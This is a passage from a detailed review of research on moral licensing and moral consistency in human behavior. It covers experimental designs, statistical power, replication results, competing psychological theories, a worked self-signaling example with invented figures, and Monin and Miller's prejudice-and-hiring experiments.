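# How one moral or immoral act affects later behavior: licensing, consistency and the self-concept

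## The question, the standard experiment and the four possible results

Research on sequential moral behavior examines how one moral or immoral act affects the next. For example, a person might volunteer at a community center in the morning and fill out a tax return in the afternoon, with some additional income to declare. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) open *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* with nearly the same case. The volunteering might make the person more honest about the income, since people like to act in line with what they have just done. It might instead make the person less honest, as though the morning's work had earned an exemption, or it might make no difference.

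The answer matters to anyone who tries to get people to do good things, such as give blood or save electricity. Their efforts achieve more than planned if one good act leads to others, but part of the benefit is lost if it leads to worse behavior elsewhere.

### The standard experiment

Psychologists decide at random who performs the first act, because people who choose to do it probably differ in many other ways from people who don't. For example, if volunteers filed more honest tax returns than other people, volunteering might not be the reason. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that most of this research shares, called the sequential moral behavior experiment.

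The researcher randomly divides participants into groups and assigns one group a good act (or, in other experiments, a bad one). Participants may perform the act, such as signing a petition, recall and describe an occasion when they helped somebody, or imagine an act such as volunteering. Some researchers have participants describe their character instead, by writing a short story about themselves using words like "generous" and "fair". Ferguson and colleagues gathered 217 comparisons between a good-act group and a control group. In 75 of them people performed the act, in 45 they recalled one, and in 93 the act was hypothetical, a category that includes the story-writing task. In well over half of these comparisons, then, participants did not perform a good act during the experiment.

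Meanwhile, a control group does something with no moral content, such as recalling a trip to the shopping mall, or does nothing. Everyone then faces the same second situation, and the researcher measures what they do in it, which is called the target behavior. It may be good, like giving part of a bonus to charity, or bad, like cheating on a paid math task. In nearly half of the 217 comparisons, the target behavior was hypothetical, meaning that people reported what they would do. Blanken and colleagues point out that such reports can be hard to interpret. Someone who has just recalled a good deed may report less willingness to volunteer because recalling it has made them less generous, or more honest about how little time they have.

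Participants may guess that the two tasks belong together, so some researchers present them as separate studies by separate teams. The second task usually follows soon after the first. Ferguson and colleagues accepted only experiments that measured the target behavior in the same session as the first act, because people do other good and bad things between sessions that could change the result. This rule is sensible, but it limits their figures to effects within one sitting. The figures don't cover, for example, whether volunteering in the morning affects how someone fills in a tax return that afternoon.

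A difference between the groups can take four forms.

| First act | Target behavior, compared with the control group | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Worse | Moral licensing | After volunteering, people leave more income off a tax return |
| Good | Better | Positive consistency | After volunteering, people declare their income more fully |
| Bad | Better | Moral compensation, also called moral cleansing | After lying to a friend, people give more to charity |
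| Bad | Worse | Negative consistency | After lying to a friend, people cheat more on a test |

Moral balancing covers both licensing and compensation, because people switch between good and bad behavior in each. All four names describe a difference between a group's average behavior and the control group's. If the control group gives an average of $5 to charity and the good-act group gives $4, the result is licensing, even though everyone in the good-act group may have been generous by ordinary standards. If half the people in an experiment became more generous and half became less generous by the same amount, the average would not change, and the researcher could not easily distinguish this from an act that changed nobody.

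### Why the control group matters

Many experiments have compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one, without including a neutral group. Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, call these "donut" designs because the middle is missing, and argue that they leave it unclear whether any licensing occurred.

Suppose that people who recalled a bad deed give $6 to charity and people who recalled a good deed give $5. The $1 gap looks like balancing, but it fits three different results, depending on what a neutral group would have given. If the neutral group would have given $6, the good deed lowered giving, which is licensing. If it would have given $5, the good deed had no effect and the bad deed raised giving, which is compensation. If it would have given $4, both deeds raised giving, so the bad deed produced compensation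 and the good deed produced positive consistency, the opposite of licensing.

This has happened with real data. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) asked 940 people online to write a story using nine positive, negative or neutral trait words. Participants then chose how much of a possible $10 bonus they would donate. The negative-word group pledged more than the positive-word group, which could have been reported as licensing in a donut design, where there is no neutral group. But the positive-word group gave about as much as the neutral group (p = .729, meaning that a gap this size would turn up by chance very often). Only the negative-word group differed from the neutral group, so the study found compensation and no sign of licensing.

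Ferguson and colleagues excluded experiments without a neutral control for this reason. Blanken and colleagues included them in their earlier meta-analysis and were surprised to find that the average effect was almost the same whether good was compared with bad or with neutral. The comparison with bad should show a larger effect, because it adds the two kinds of balancing together. Perhaps compensation is weak. Blanken and colleagues also suggest that people who struggle to remember doing anything bad may conclude that they are rather good, in which case the "bad" group is not what the researcher intended.

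### Domains and behavioral spillover

A domain is the area of life an act belongs to, such as charity, honesty, prejudice or the environment. Someone who recycles and then supports a fund for greener buildings stays within one domain, while someone who buys environmentally friendly products and then cheats for money moves from one domain to another, as does the volunteer who hides income.

The claim that an act affects behavior in a different domain is more striking than the claim that it affects behavior in the same one. If rejecting a racist statement changes how a person later judges a job applicant, the person's view of their own prejudice could be enough to explain it. If shopping affects cheating, something more general has to connect them. A common candidate is the self-concept, a person's beliefs about what kind of person they are.

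Deciding which domain an act belongs to takes judgment. Two people coded the experiments for Blanken and colleagues, and they agreed much less about domain (.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about the other features (.92 or higher). It is also unsettled whether licensing is weaker across domains. Xiao, Li and Au (2024) repeated a well-known experiment on prejudice and found no evidence that a good act has a weaker licensing effect when it comes from a different domain.

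Behavioral spillover is the broader term for any effect of one behavior on a later, different behavior, within a domain or across domains. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* (Krpan, Galizzi and Dolan, 2019) describes it as a chain in which an intervention changes behavior 1, and the researcher then compares behavior 2 with that of a randomly chosen control group that had no intervention. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers paid people either 2 or 10 pence for each step on an exercise stepper. Both payments produced more steps than no payment. Only the higher payment changed what people ate afterward, and those people took in more calories than they had burned. This pattern resembles licensing, although the experiment involved no moral behavior in the usual sense.

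It also shows that the method can't separate one effect of an intervention from another. The larger payment might have changed people's eating by giving them more money to spend, regardless of what they thought about their exercise.

### Effect size, power and publication bias

Researchers measure generosity in dollars, cheating in points and prejudice on rating scales. To compare results across these measures, they divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary around the average. The result is the effect size, written as d, or as g when it includes a slight correction for small samples.

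Suppose a control group gives $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $3. If people who have just done a good deed give $4.10, the difference is $0.90, or 0.3 standard deviations (d = 0.3). If the distributions are bell-shaped, about 62 percent of the good-deed group give less than the control group's average, compared with 50 percent if the deed had no effect. The two distributions overlap by about 88 percent. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who did the good deed gives less about 58 percent of the time. An effect of this size could matter across a whole population, but it barely helps predict what any one volunteer will do with a tax return.

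By convention, balancing has a positive sign and consistency a negative one:

- after a good act, a positive d means licensing and a negative d means positive consistency;
- after a bad act, a positive d means compensation and a negative d means negative consistency.

One awkward result is that "positive consistency" always carries a minus sign. The "positive" refers to the good behavior.

Detecting a small effect takes a large experiment. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a statistically significant result when the effect is real. "Significant" usually means that a difference at least that large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which takes about 175 people per group for d = 0.3. Blanken and colleagues give a similar figure of 165 per group for d = 0.31. Halving the effect quadruples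 the number of people needed, so d = 0.15 takes roughly 700 per group.

Few experiments have been close to that size. The median sample in the good-act comparisons that Ferguson and colleagues collected was 84 people, or about 42 per group. An experiment of that size has just over a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Blanken and colleagues estimated the average power of the licensing studies they reviewed at 28 percent.

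Low power hides some real effects and exaggerates those that reach significance. With 42 people per group, a difference has to be about 0.43 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, an experiment can reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. Publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others, then fills the journals with these exaggerated results. Blanken and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 in published licensing studies and 0.11 in unpublished ones. They acknowledge that weaker methods in the unpublished studies may explain some of the gap, but the gap is very large.

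They also drew a funnel plot, a chart that sets each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly to both sides, forming a funnel. One side was thin because few of the small published licensing studies had found small or reversed effects. The method gave an estimate of 21 missing studies, in addition to the 57 published.

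### A short history

Psychologists initially expected people to behave consistently. Fritz Heider, in his balance theory of 1946, and Leon Festinger, in his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, both proposed that people want their thoughts and actions to fit together. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Much of the later evidence for positive consistency comes from similar experiments with requests for help or donations.

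The contrary idea took longer to catch on. In 1990, Mordecai Nisan proposed that people keep something like a moral balance, which good acts raise and bad acts lower. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made licensing a popular research topic in 2001, when they found that people who had rejected prejudiced statements were afterward more willing to make a discriminatory hiring choice. By 2015, Blanken and colleagues had counted more than 50 published licensing studies.

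When other researchers repeated the experiments with more people, many of the effects shrank or vanished. In 2016, a multi-laboratory project with 3,286 participants reproduced Monin and Miller's result, but with an effect of d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Other well-known findings did not replicate, and one replication found the opposite effect. In the broadest check so far, *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times the original size. Nearly three-quarters of the original findings had been licensing effects. Of the 25 findings in the replications, two showed licensing (one of them only marginally), five showed consistency and 18 showed neither. The original studies had a median power of 11 percent to detect effects of the size the replications found.

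Researchers still disagree about whether that rules out licensing as a general effect. *Moral Licensing* tested only experiments that could be run online, where participants are mostly alone. A newer meta-analysis of 115 experiments, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), put the average effect at 0.65 when somebody was watching the participants and at 0.13 when nobody was. After correction for publication bias, these estimates fell to 0.51 and about zero. If the difference is real, it would explain many of the failed online replications and suggest that licensing has more to do with how people look to others than with how they see themselves.

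## Why one act might change the next: the theories and a worked model

A popular explanation for licensing is that a good deed makes people feel good enough about themselves to relax, but this must be incomplete if licensing depends on being watched. Several other theories exist. Some predict licensing and some predict consistency, and psychologists designed most of them to explain only one or two of the four results. Laying each theory out as a chain of steps is helpful because two theories can start from the same step and end with opposite predictions.

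### Moral credits

The theory of moral credits developed from Nisan's idea of a moral balance. A good act raises a person's moral self-image, meaning how moral the person feels at a given moment. Everyone has a level at which they feel comfortably moral. If a good act lifts them above that level, they can then do something bad and still feel all right about themselves, which is licensing. If a bad act pushes them below it, they compensate by doing something good to get back to it.

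Licensing is usually compared to a bank account, where good acts add credits and bad acts use them up. A volunteer who hides income on a tax return knows that this is dishonest, but feels entitled to do it because of the morning's work. According to Merritt, Effron and Monin in *Moral Self-Licensing* (2010), this implies that people with credits should judge the bad act just as harshly as people without them, and differ only in how comfortable they are doing it. They should feel worse about themselves afterward, because they have used up some of their credits. The license should also run out after a limited number of bad acts.

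Early versions of the theory did not specify when a good act would fail to license a bad one. Later versions add that people avoid using their credits in ways that would make them look like hypocrites. Ferguson and colleagues explain that a good act therefore cannot license a second act that is both clearly wrong and in the same domain. Campaigning against racism would not license an openly racist remark, but it might license padding an expense claim. The theory makes no such exception after a bad act, and predicts that the worse the act, the more a person will do to make up for it. Ferguson and colleagues infer that people will do more to make up for harming someone than for failing to help, since people generally judge harm more severely.

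One weakness is that nobody observes the comfortable level directly. If a good act leads to another good act, a supporter of the theory can reply that the person had not reached that level yet. The theory rules out very little unless researchers measure how moral each person feels before and after the first act.

### Moral credentials

Monin and Miller explained their own results differently. In their theory of moral credentials, a good act gives people evidence of their good character. When they then face a second act that might be wrong or might be innocent, they use that evidence to decide that it is innocent. They don't need the good act to make up for a bad one, because they don't think they have done anything bad.

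Merritt and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario from the original experiments. A police chief in a small town has to hire a new officer. The white officers on the force are hostile to Black colleagues, and one Black officer has already resigned. Participants had to say whether the job was better suited to a white person. They might say yes out of prejudice, or out of concern for how a Black recruit would be treated. People who have just shown that they aren't prejudiced can be confident that concern is their real reason, so they say yes more readily.

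The moral credentials theory applies more narrowly than moral credits. The second act has to be ambiguous, since a good record can't make an openly racist remark look innocent. It also has to be in the same domain as the first, because a record of treating women fairly has no bearing on whether someone stole money. Where the theory does apply, people should see the second act more favorably than the control group does, and the license shouldn't run out, however often they use it.

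The two theories also differ on the self-concept. Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann (2022), in *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, point out that moral credits require the moral self-concept to rise and fall with each act, while moral credentials leave it unchanged. Licensing without any change in how people see themselves would therefore be evidence against credits but not against credentials.

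Merritt and colleagues regard credits and credentials as separate routes to licensing that can operate at the same time. Some of their evidence comes from Effron and Monin's study of how people judge others. Participants read about an executive who had promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. In one version he suggested that African Americans make poor managers, and in another he said he had considered only competence. Some participants also read that he had an admirable record, either on race or in another area.

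Participants were more lenient toward a man with a good record, except when his act was blatant and his record was in the same domain. Then they thought he was a hypocrite. When the act was ambiguous and his record was on race, they were lenient because they no longer thought he had discriminated, as the credentials theory predicts. When his record was in a different domain, they excused him but still thought he had done wrong, as the credits theory predicts.

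This is good evidence that people can reason in both ways, but weaker evidence about what they do themselves, because they may make excuses for themselves that they wouldn't accept from an executive in a story. Having two explanations also makes licensing harder to disprove. Credentials can explain licensing within a domain and credits can explain it across domains, so only finer details, such as whether the license runs out, can show that either theory is wrong.

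### Self-perception and cognitive dissonance

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory starts from almost the same premise as the credentials theory. People often have no direct access to their own attitudes and traits, so they infer them from their own behavior, much as they would infer another person's. Someone who gives to charity may conclude that they are the kind of person who gives, and so give again at the next collection.

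In both theories, people take a good act as evidence of good character. In the credentials theory, this evidence removes a worry about the next act, which leads to licensing. In Bem's theory, people use it as a guide to the next act, which leads to positive consistency.

Self-perception should produce consistency only when the first act reveals something about the person and the second act is in the same domain. An act that took effort should therefore have more influence than one that took none, and a large payment should weaken the effect because it offers another explanation for the act. Recycling might lead people to see themselves as environmentalists, which is relevant to whether they take the bus but not to whether they steal. By the same reasoning, people who cheat may infer that honesty doesn't matter much to them and cheat again, which is negative consistency.

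Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance also predicts consistency, but for a different reason. People feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions clash, and they change one or the other to reduce it. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do an hour of very boring tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who received $1 for the lie later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students in the $1 group reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. Bem argued that discomfort wasn't needed to explain the result, because a student who praises a task for only $1 can infer that they liked it.

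Dissonance theory predicts that one good act will lead to another. Someone who has just helped a charity would feel inconsistent refusing its next request, so they agree. After a bad act, the theory allows two outcomes. A person who has lied to a friend can relieve the discomfort by making amends, which is compensation, or by deciding that the lie wasn't so bad, which makes the next lie easier. People presumably choose whichever is easier, but the theory doesn't predict which that will be.

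### Guilt and reputation

Guilt is a simpler explanation for compensation. Someone harms another person, feels guilty, and helps somebody because helping relieves the feeling. This explanation doesn't require people to keep a running total of good and bad acts, and it makes no prediction about what follows a good act. If the guilty person learns that the victim wasn't hurt, both the guilt and the extra helping should fade.

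In the reputation theory, the license comes from an audience. People who see someone do good think well of them and are more likely to give them the benefit of the doubt, so a small lapse does less harm to their reputation than it otherwise would. Being good all the time is demanding, and someone with a good reputation can ease off a little. By the same logic, someone who has been seen doing wrong would try to repair their reputation by doing good where others can see it.

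This theory predicts that licensing should be strong in public and weak or absent in private. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* tested this preregistered prediction and found the large gap described above. Its authors also predicted that licensing would be weaker when the second act was unambiguous. That prediction failed, which is a problem for the credentials theory too.

Do audiences really grant the license? Merritt and colleagues describe several attempts to find out, with mixed results:

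- Nisan and Gabriel Horenczyk asked Israeli seventh graders about children who were tempted to do something wrong, such as shoplifting. The seventh graders were more willing to permit this for well-behaved children than for badly behaved ones. But they were not significantly more willing to permit it for well-behaved children than for children with a mixed record, so this is another case where the middle group matters.
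- In a study by Krumm and Corning, heterosexual participants thought that ambiguous treatment of gay people was less discriminatory when the person had, for example, attended a gay rights parade. Gay participants were less forgiving.
- Czopp had participants judge a white man who made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans. When he began with "I'm not racist or anything, but", white participants thought him marginally less racist and Black participants thought him significantly more racist.

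It appears that observers do excuse people with a good record, but less readily when the doubtful act is aimed at their own group.

Some evidence also suggests that licensing doesn't need a knowing audience. In one experiment, Monin and Miller found licensing even though the person who saw the second act knew nothing about the first. This suggests that people were reassuring themselves. Merritt and colleagues caution that people on their own may still imagine how others would react if they knew. A private setting therefore weakens concern for reputation but may not remove it, so finding licensing in private doesn't completely rule out the reputation theory.

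### Where the theories conflict

The table compares the predictions. Those for credits, credentials and self-perception come from Ferguson and colleagues, and the rest follow from the steps described above.

| Theory | Good act, then an ambiguous act in the same domain | Good act, then a clear wrong in the same domain | Good act, then an act in another domain | After a bad act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
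| Moral credits | Licensing | No effect | Licensing | Compensation |
| Moral credentials | Licensing | No effect | No effect | No prediction |
| Self-perception | Positive consistency | Positive consistency | No effect | Negative consistency within the domain |
| Cognitive dissonance | Positive consistency | Positive consistency | Little or no effect | Compensation or negative consistency |
| Guilt | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Compensation |
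| Reputation | Licensing if observed | Weak licensing at most | Licensing if observed | Compensation if observed |

The theories disagree most directly about an ambiguous act in the same domain, where three predict licensing and two predict the opposite. If both kinds of process occur, they could cancel out and leave an average effect near zero. An act in another domain is a cleaner test because only the credits and reputation theories predict licensing there, and removing the audience should distinguish between them.

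The theories also make different predictions about what happens when the first act requires more sacrifice. If good deeds work like deposits in a bank account, a greater sacrifice should earn more credit and license a worse act. In self-perception theory, a greater sacrifice is stronger evidence of character and should lead to more consistency.

### Attempts to predict the direction

Researchers have reported both licensing and consistency, so several have looked for a rule that predicts which will occur. In *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin group the proposed rules under five themes: construal level, progress versus commitment, identification, value reflection and ambiguity.

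Construal level means how abstractly people think about an act. Reimers and colleagues explain that people tend to think about why someone would do something when it is distant, and about how when it is near. Conway and Peetz, in *When Does Feeling Moral Actually Make You a Better Person?* (2012), asked participants to recall moral or immoral behavior from either the recent or the distant past. Those who recalled recent acts then shifted in the opposite moral direction, while those who recalled distant moral behavior stayed consistent with it. In another of their three studies, participants recalled their acts either concretely or abstractly. Their willingness to donate real money followed the same pattern, with concrete recall working like recent acts and abstract recall like distant ones. The result for concrete recall has not held up well. Ferguson and colleagues describe a replication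 in which people who recalled a recent good act gave more than those who recalled a bad or neutral one.

The contrast between progress and commitment comes from research on motivation. Students who see an evening of study as a sign of commitment to a good grade tend to study more, while those who see it as progress toward the grade tend to go out with friends. Labels may encourage people to see their acts as signs of commitment. In a 1975 study that Merritt and colleagues cite, fifth graders who were repeatedly told that they were tidy littered less than those who were told that they should be tidy.

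Identification is how much a person already cares about the value involved. In a study of Democrats, Effron, Cameron and Monin gave some participants a chance to endorse Barack Obama. Participants then divided money between an organization serving a white community and one serving a Black community. Endorsing Obama led those who scored high on a measure of prejudice to give more to the white organization. It led those who scored low to give more to the Black organization, although this effect was only marginally significant. Perhaps the endorsement reminded low scorers of something they cared about and let high scorers feel they had done their part.

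Value reflection means thinking about the principles behind an act. How people reason about ethics may also matter. *Rules or Consequences?* (Cornelissen and colleagues, 2013) reports three studies in which people who focused on outcomes tended toward balancing and people who focused on rules tended toward consistency. Good outcomes can offset bad ones, but keeping one promise doesn't make it acceptable to break the next.

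The last theme is ambiguity, which also came up in the credentials theory. Licensing can occur when the second act is ambiguous, but a blatantly immoral act threatens the person's view of themselves.

Mullen and Monin combine the themes into a general rule. People tend to be consistent when they think abstractly about how an act connects with their values. They tend toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished, unless the second act would blatantly threaten an identity they cherish. The rule is plausible, but Mullen and Monin found almost no studies that showed significant consistency in one condition and significant balancing in another.

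This gap is serious because a rule for predicting the direction of the effect needs evidence of both licensing and consistency. Many studies found a significant interaction, which means that the effect of the first act differed between two conditions. But there would also be an interaction if the licensing effect were 0.4 when people think concretely and zero when they think abstractly. That result would show that abstract thinking prevents licensing, but not that it produces consistency.

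Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, offer a more compact explanation based on moral identity, or how central morality is to a person's self-concept. People can conclude from a good act that they aren't immoral, and they can also conclude that morality is a core part of who they are. Effron and Conway argue that licensing is most likely when people draw only the first conclusion. They expect people to act consistently when moral identity is on their minds.

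Ferguson and colleagues report that Effron and Conway also list the conditions for each result. Licensing should follow when the good act required no sacrifice, when people focus on its immediate consequences or on their progress toward a goal, or when they are too mentally tired to reflect. Consistency should follow when the act required a sacrifice, when people focus on their values or their commitment, or when they have the energy to think about what the act means. The theory overlaps with self-perception, but it doesn't assume that people learn who they are from the act. The act or the experimenter's instructions may simply remind them that they care about being moral.

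It is hard to know what a given task brings to mind. Asking people to describe a time when they helped someone could make them think about a finished job or about the kind of person they want to be. If researchers decide which it was after seeing the results, they can make the theory fit any result. When Ferguson and colleagues classified tasks by their design and pooled the experiments, this distinction did not predict the direction of the effect, and most of the other theories' predictions also failed.

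### Self-signaling models

Economists have modeled some of these ideas mathematically. In a self-signaling model, people are unsure of their own character and treat their choices as evidence about it. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec set out an early version in *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making* (2003). In their model, an act affects people both through its ordinary results and through the pleasure or pain of what it reveals about them.

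The best-known model of this kind for moral behavior is Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). They assume that people have some sense of their values when they act but may not remember it later, and that deeds are easier to remember than motives. Someone who volunteered for a year may later forget exactly why, and conclude from having done it that they must care about other people. They can also anticipate this, and volunteer partly to have that evidence later. In the model, people may want the evidence because it is pleasant to think well of oneself, and because believing that something matters can help them stick with it when they are tempted to quit.

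In a self-signaling model, people act partly to be able to draw a conclusion about themselves, whereas in self-perception theory they draw conclusions from acts that they did for other reasons. Some of the research that Merritt and colleagues review fits the self-signaling model. In one study, participants learned that in 24 hours they would have to choose between a Black and a white job applicant. When the white applicant was better qualified, participants described more of a set of ambiguous incidents as racist, apparently to establish their sensitivity before making a choice that might look prejudiced. They may have been trying to convince the experimenter as well as themselves.

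Bénabou and Tirole's model can produce both licensing and consistency. People have the strongest motive to seek evidence that they are caring when they are unsure of it. Someone who is certain of being caring gains little from further proof, and so does someone who is nearly certain of being uncaring, because one good deed won't change their mind. The motive to do good therefore rises and then falls as people's opinion of themselves improves. A good deed that raises someone's opinion from very low to middling encourages the next one, which is consistency, while a deed that raises it from middling to high discourages the next one, which is licensing.

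The model has a second source of consistency. Good deeds can build up things that are worth more to a caring person, such as friendships at the community center or a career in a charity. As people gain more of these things, they have a stronger wish to believe that they care and do more to support that belief, so their commitment can escalate.

The assumption about memory makes the model harder to apply to experiments. Participants usually face the second act within the same hour, when they should still remember why they did the first. Bénabou and Tirole's version seems better suited to behavior over months. Bodner and Prelec's idea can work within an hour, because they assume people lack full insight into their own character even while acting.

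### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people are either caring or uncaring, and Maria thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is caring. She then does a demanding good deed, such as giving up a month of Saturdays to work in a shelter. Suppose 60 percent of caring people would do this and 10 percent of uncaring people would.

What should Maria now believe? Imagine 100 caring people and 100 uncaring people who all get the chance. Sixty of the caring people do the deed and ten of the uncaring people do, which makes 70 in total. Sixty of those 70 are caring, so the probability that Maria is caring rises to 60/70, or 0.86. In general, if p is the earlier belief, a is the share of caring people who do the act and b is the share of uncaring people who do it, Bayes' rule gives:

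new belief = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

An easy deed, like signing a petition, is much weaker evidence that a person is caring, because most uncaring people would do it too. A deed that everyone would do for the payment offered is no evidence. A bad act that few caring people commit sharply lowers the person's belief that they are caring.

| Maria's first act | Caring people who do it | Uncaring people who do it | Belief that she is caring | Chance of another costly deed, if she acts on the trait | Distance below a target of 0.7 |
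|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Deed that everyone does for the payment | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Cheap good deed | 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Costly good deed | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.53 | Above target |
| Bad act | 5% | 30% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The last two columns are based on different rules for turning the belief into behavior. Under the first rule, Maria acts on the trait she infers. Before the costly deed, her chance of doing such a deed is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.35. Afterward it is 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1, or 0.53. This increase is positive consistency, which self-perception theory predicts. After a bad act, the same rule lowers her chance to 0.17, which is negative consistency.

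Under the second rule, Maria wants to think of herself as a reasonably caring person and does good deeds only while her belief that she is one is below a target of 0.7. She starts at 0.5, so she does the demanding deed. That raises her belief to 0.86, so she stops doing good deeds. This is licensing, much as the moral credits theory describes it. The easy deed raises her belief only to 0.56, so she carries on. If she also tries harder the further she is below the target, a bad act leads to compensation, because it widens the gap between her belief and the target from 0.20 to 0.56.

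Maria's self-concept rises from 0.50 to 0.86 in both cases, but her behavior moves in opposite directions. A change in the self-concept therefore doesn't determine whether licensing or consistency will follow. Researchers who show that a good deed makes people feel more caring still need to find out how that belief affects later behavior. Whether a good deed changes the self-concept at all is a separate question that requires direct measurement.

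The target simplifies the example, but Bénabou and Tirole's rising and falling motive also appears in the same figures without one. Suppose that Maria does costly deeds for the evidence they provide, and that the value of this evidence is the difference between what she would believe after doing the deed and after refusing. If her belief starts at 0.5, it would move to 0.86 if she did the deed or 0.31 if she refused, a difference of 0.55. If it starts at 0.86, it would move to 0.97 or 0.73, a difference of just under 0.25, so she has less reason to do the second deed than the first.

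Now suppose she starts with a very low opinion of herself, at 0.05. Doing the deed would raise it to 0.24 and refusing would lower it to 0.02, a difference of 0.22. If something persuades her to do it anyway, the first deed encourages a second, which is now worth 0.53 to her because she is less sure what kind of person she is and evidence changes her opinion more. Bénabou and Tirole's actual model is more complicated, since uncaring people may also do good deeds to convince themselves that they care, which makes those deeds weaker evidence.

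The rise from 0.35 to 0.53 could occur without the deed having any effect on Maria. A stranger who knew only that she had chosen to work in the shelter would make the same forecast, because caring people choose it more often. In real experiments, random assignment removes this sorting and leaves only the effect of the belief itself. There will be such an effect only if Maria acts on what she thinks she is like.

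The other is that researchers usually want everyone in the good-act group to complete the good act. In one of Monin and Miller's experiments, the best-qualified of five job candidates was Black, and nearly all the participants chose him. The table implies that people should learn almost nothing about themselves from an act that nearly everyone does. If the act licenses them anyway, they may be overlooking how many others would have done the same. Or perhaps they learned nothing new and the choice only gave them evidence they could cite, as the credentials and reputation theories would suggest.

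### From one domain to another

The example also shows why effects across domains should usually be small. Suppose 80 percent of caring people and 60 percent of uncaring people are honest on their tax returns. Before the costly deed, Maria's chance of filing an honest return is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.70. Afterward it is 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.6, or 0.77. The deed raises her chance of another costly deed by 18 percentage points, but her chance of filing an honest return by only 7.

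The size of the spillover is the change in belief multiplied by how much the trait matters for the second behavior. Caring and uncaring people differ by 50 percentage points in how often they do the costly deed and by 20 in how often they are honest, so the same change in belief has less than half the effect on honesty. If they were equally honest, there would be no effect, however much Maria's view of herself had changed. Licensing across domains is limited in a similar way, because Maria will relax about her taxes after working in the shelter only if she regards both as evidence of the same quality.

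An experiment would need about 120 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 35 to 53 percent, but about 600 per group for a rise from 70 to 77 percent. Most of these experiments have had far fewer than 600 per group.

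## Laboratory experiments that begin with a good act

When researchers decide at random who does a good act, a reliable difference in the target behavior must come from something in the first task, but not necessarily from the good act itself. Reading a sexist statement, writing the word "kind" or looking at environmentally friendly products could affect later behavior even in people who have done nothing good. Several of the founding experiments included extra groups to rule this out, but their samples were already small, and each extra group left fewer people in the others.

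### Prejudice and hiring

Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001) reports three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In the first, 200 students completed an anonymous survey. One group judged whether five blatantly sexist statements, such as "Most women are not really smart," were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 statements, and the second rejected 2.49. A third group saw no statements.

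Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with contractors. They rated whether the job suited one gender better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant it suited both equally and 7 meant it suited men much better. The "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3 and the group that saw no statements 4.5.

Unexpectedly, only the men showed the effect. The 30 men in the "most" group averaged 5.1, compared with 4.6 for men who saw no statements, while the women's averages hardly differed. Monin and Miller suggest that the statements insulted the women, some of whom said they were annoyed. This is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. To test whether reading the statements was enough to produce the effect, they had another 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting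 them. This had no effect on the men's views about the job.

In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white woman, a Black man or, in the control group, a white man, and the other four were always white men. About 83 percent of students chose the strongest applicant. They then answered either the cement company question or the one about the police chief. Students whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further toward a man or a white person for the next job (4.8 compared with 4.4). This time men and women responded alike.

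The third experiment suggests that licensing doesn't require an audience who knows about the good act. Some students chose the Black applicant in front of one experimenter and answered the police question for another, who knew nothing about the choice. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9) and higher than the control group (4.2). But only 30 students took part, and just nine of them met the second experimenter, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two audiences.

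All these averages are close to the neutral point. The scenarios are also deliberately ambiguous, and Monin and Miller describe people with credentials as freer to answer honestly. Whether the licensed answer is worse behavior depends on why someone gave it, which we can't tell from a rating.

A later study used better comparisons. As Merritt and colleagues describe it, Effron, Cameron and Monin asked Obama supporters the police question shortly before the 2008 election. Supporters who had just been given a chance to endorse Obama said the job suited a white person better, while those in the baseline group said it suited both races equally. Neither endorsing John Kerry, a white Democrat, nor picking out Obama as the younger of two candidates had this effect. The effect therefore seems to require an act that expresses a view about race, and not just stating a political preference or thinking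 about a successful Black politician.

### Writing about, recalling and imagining good deeds

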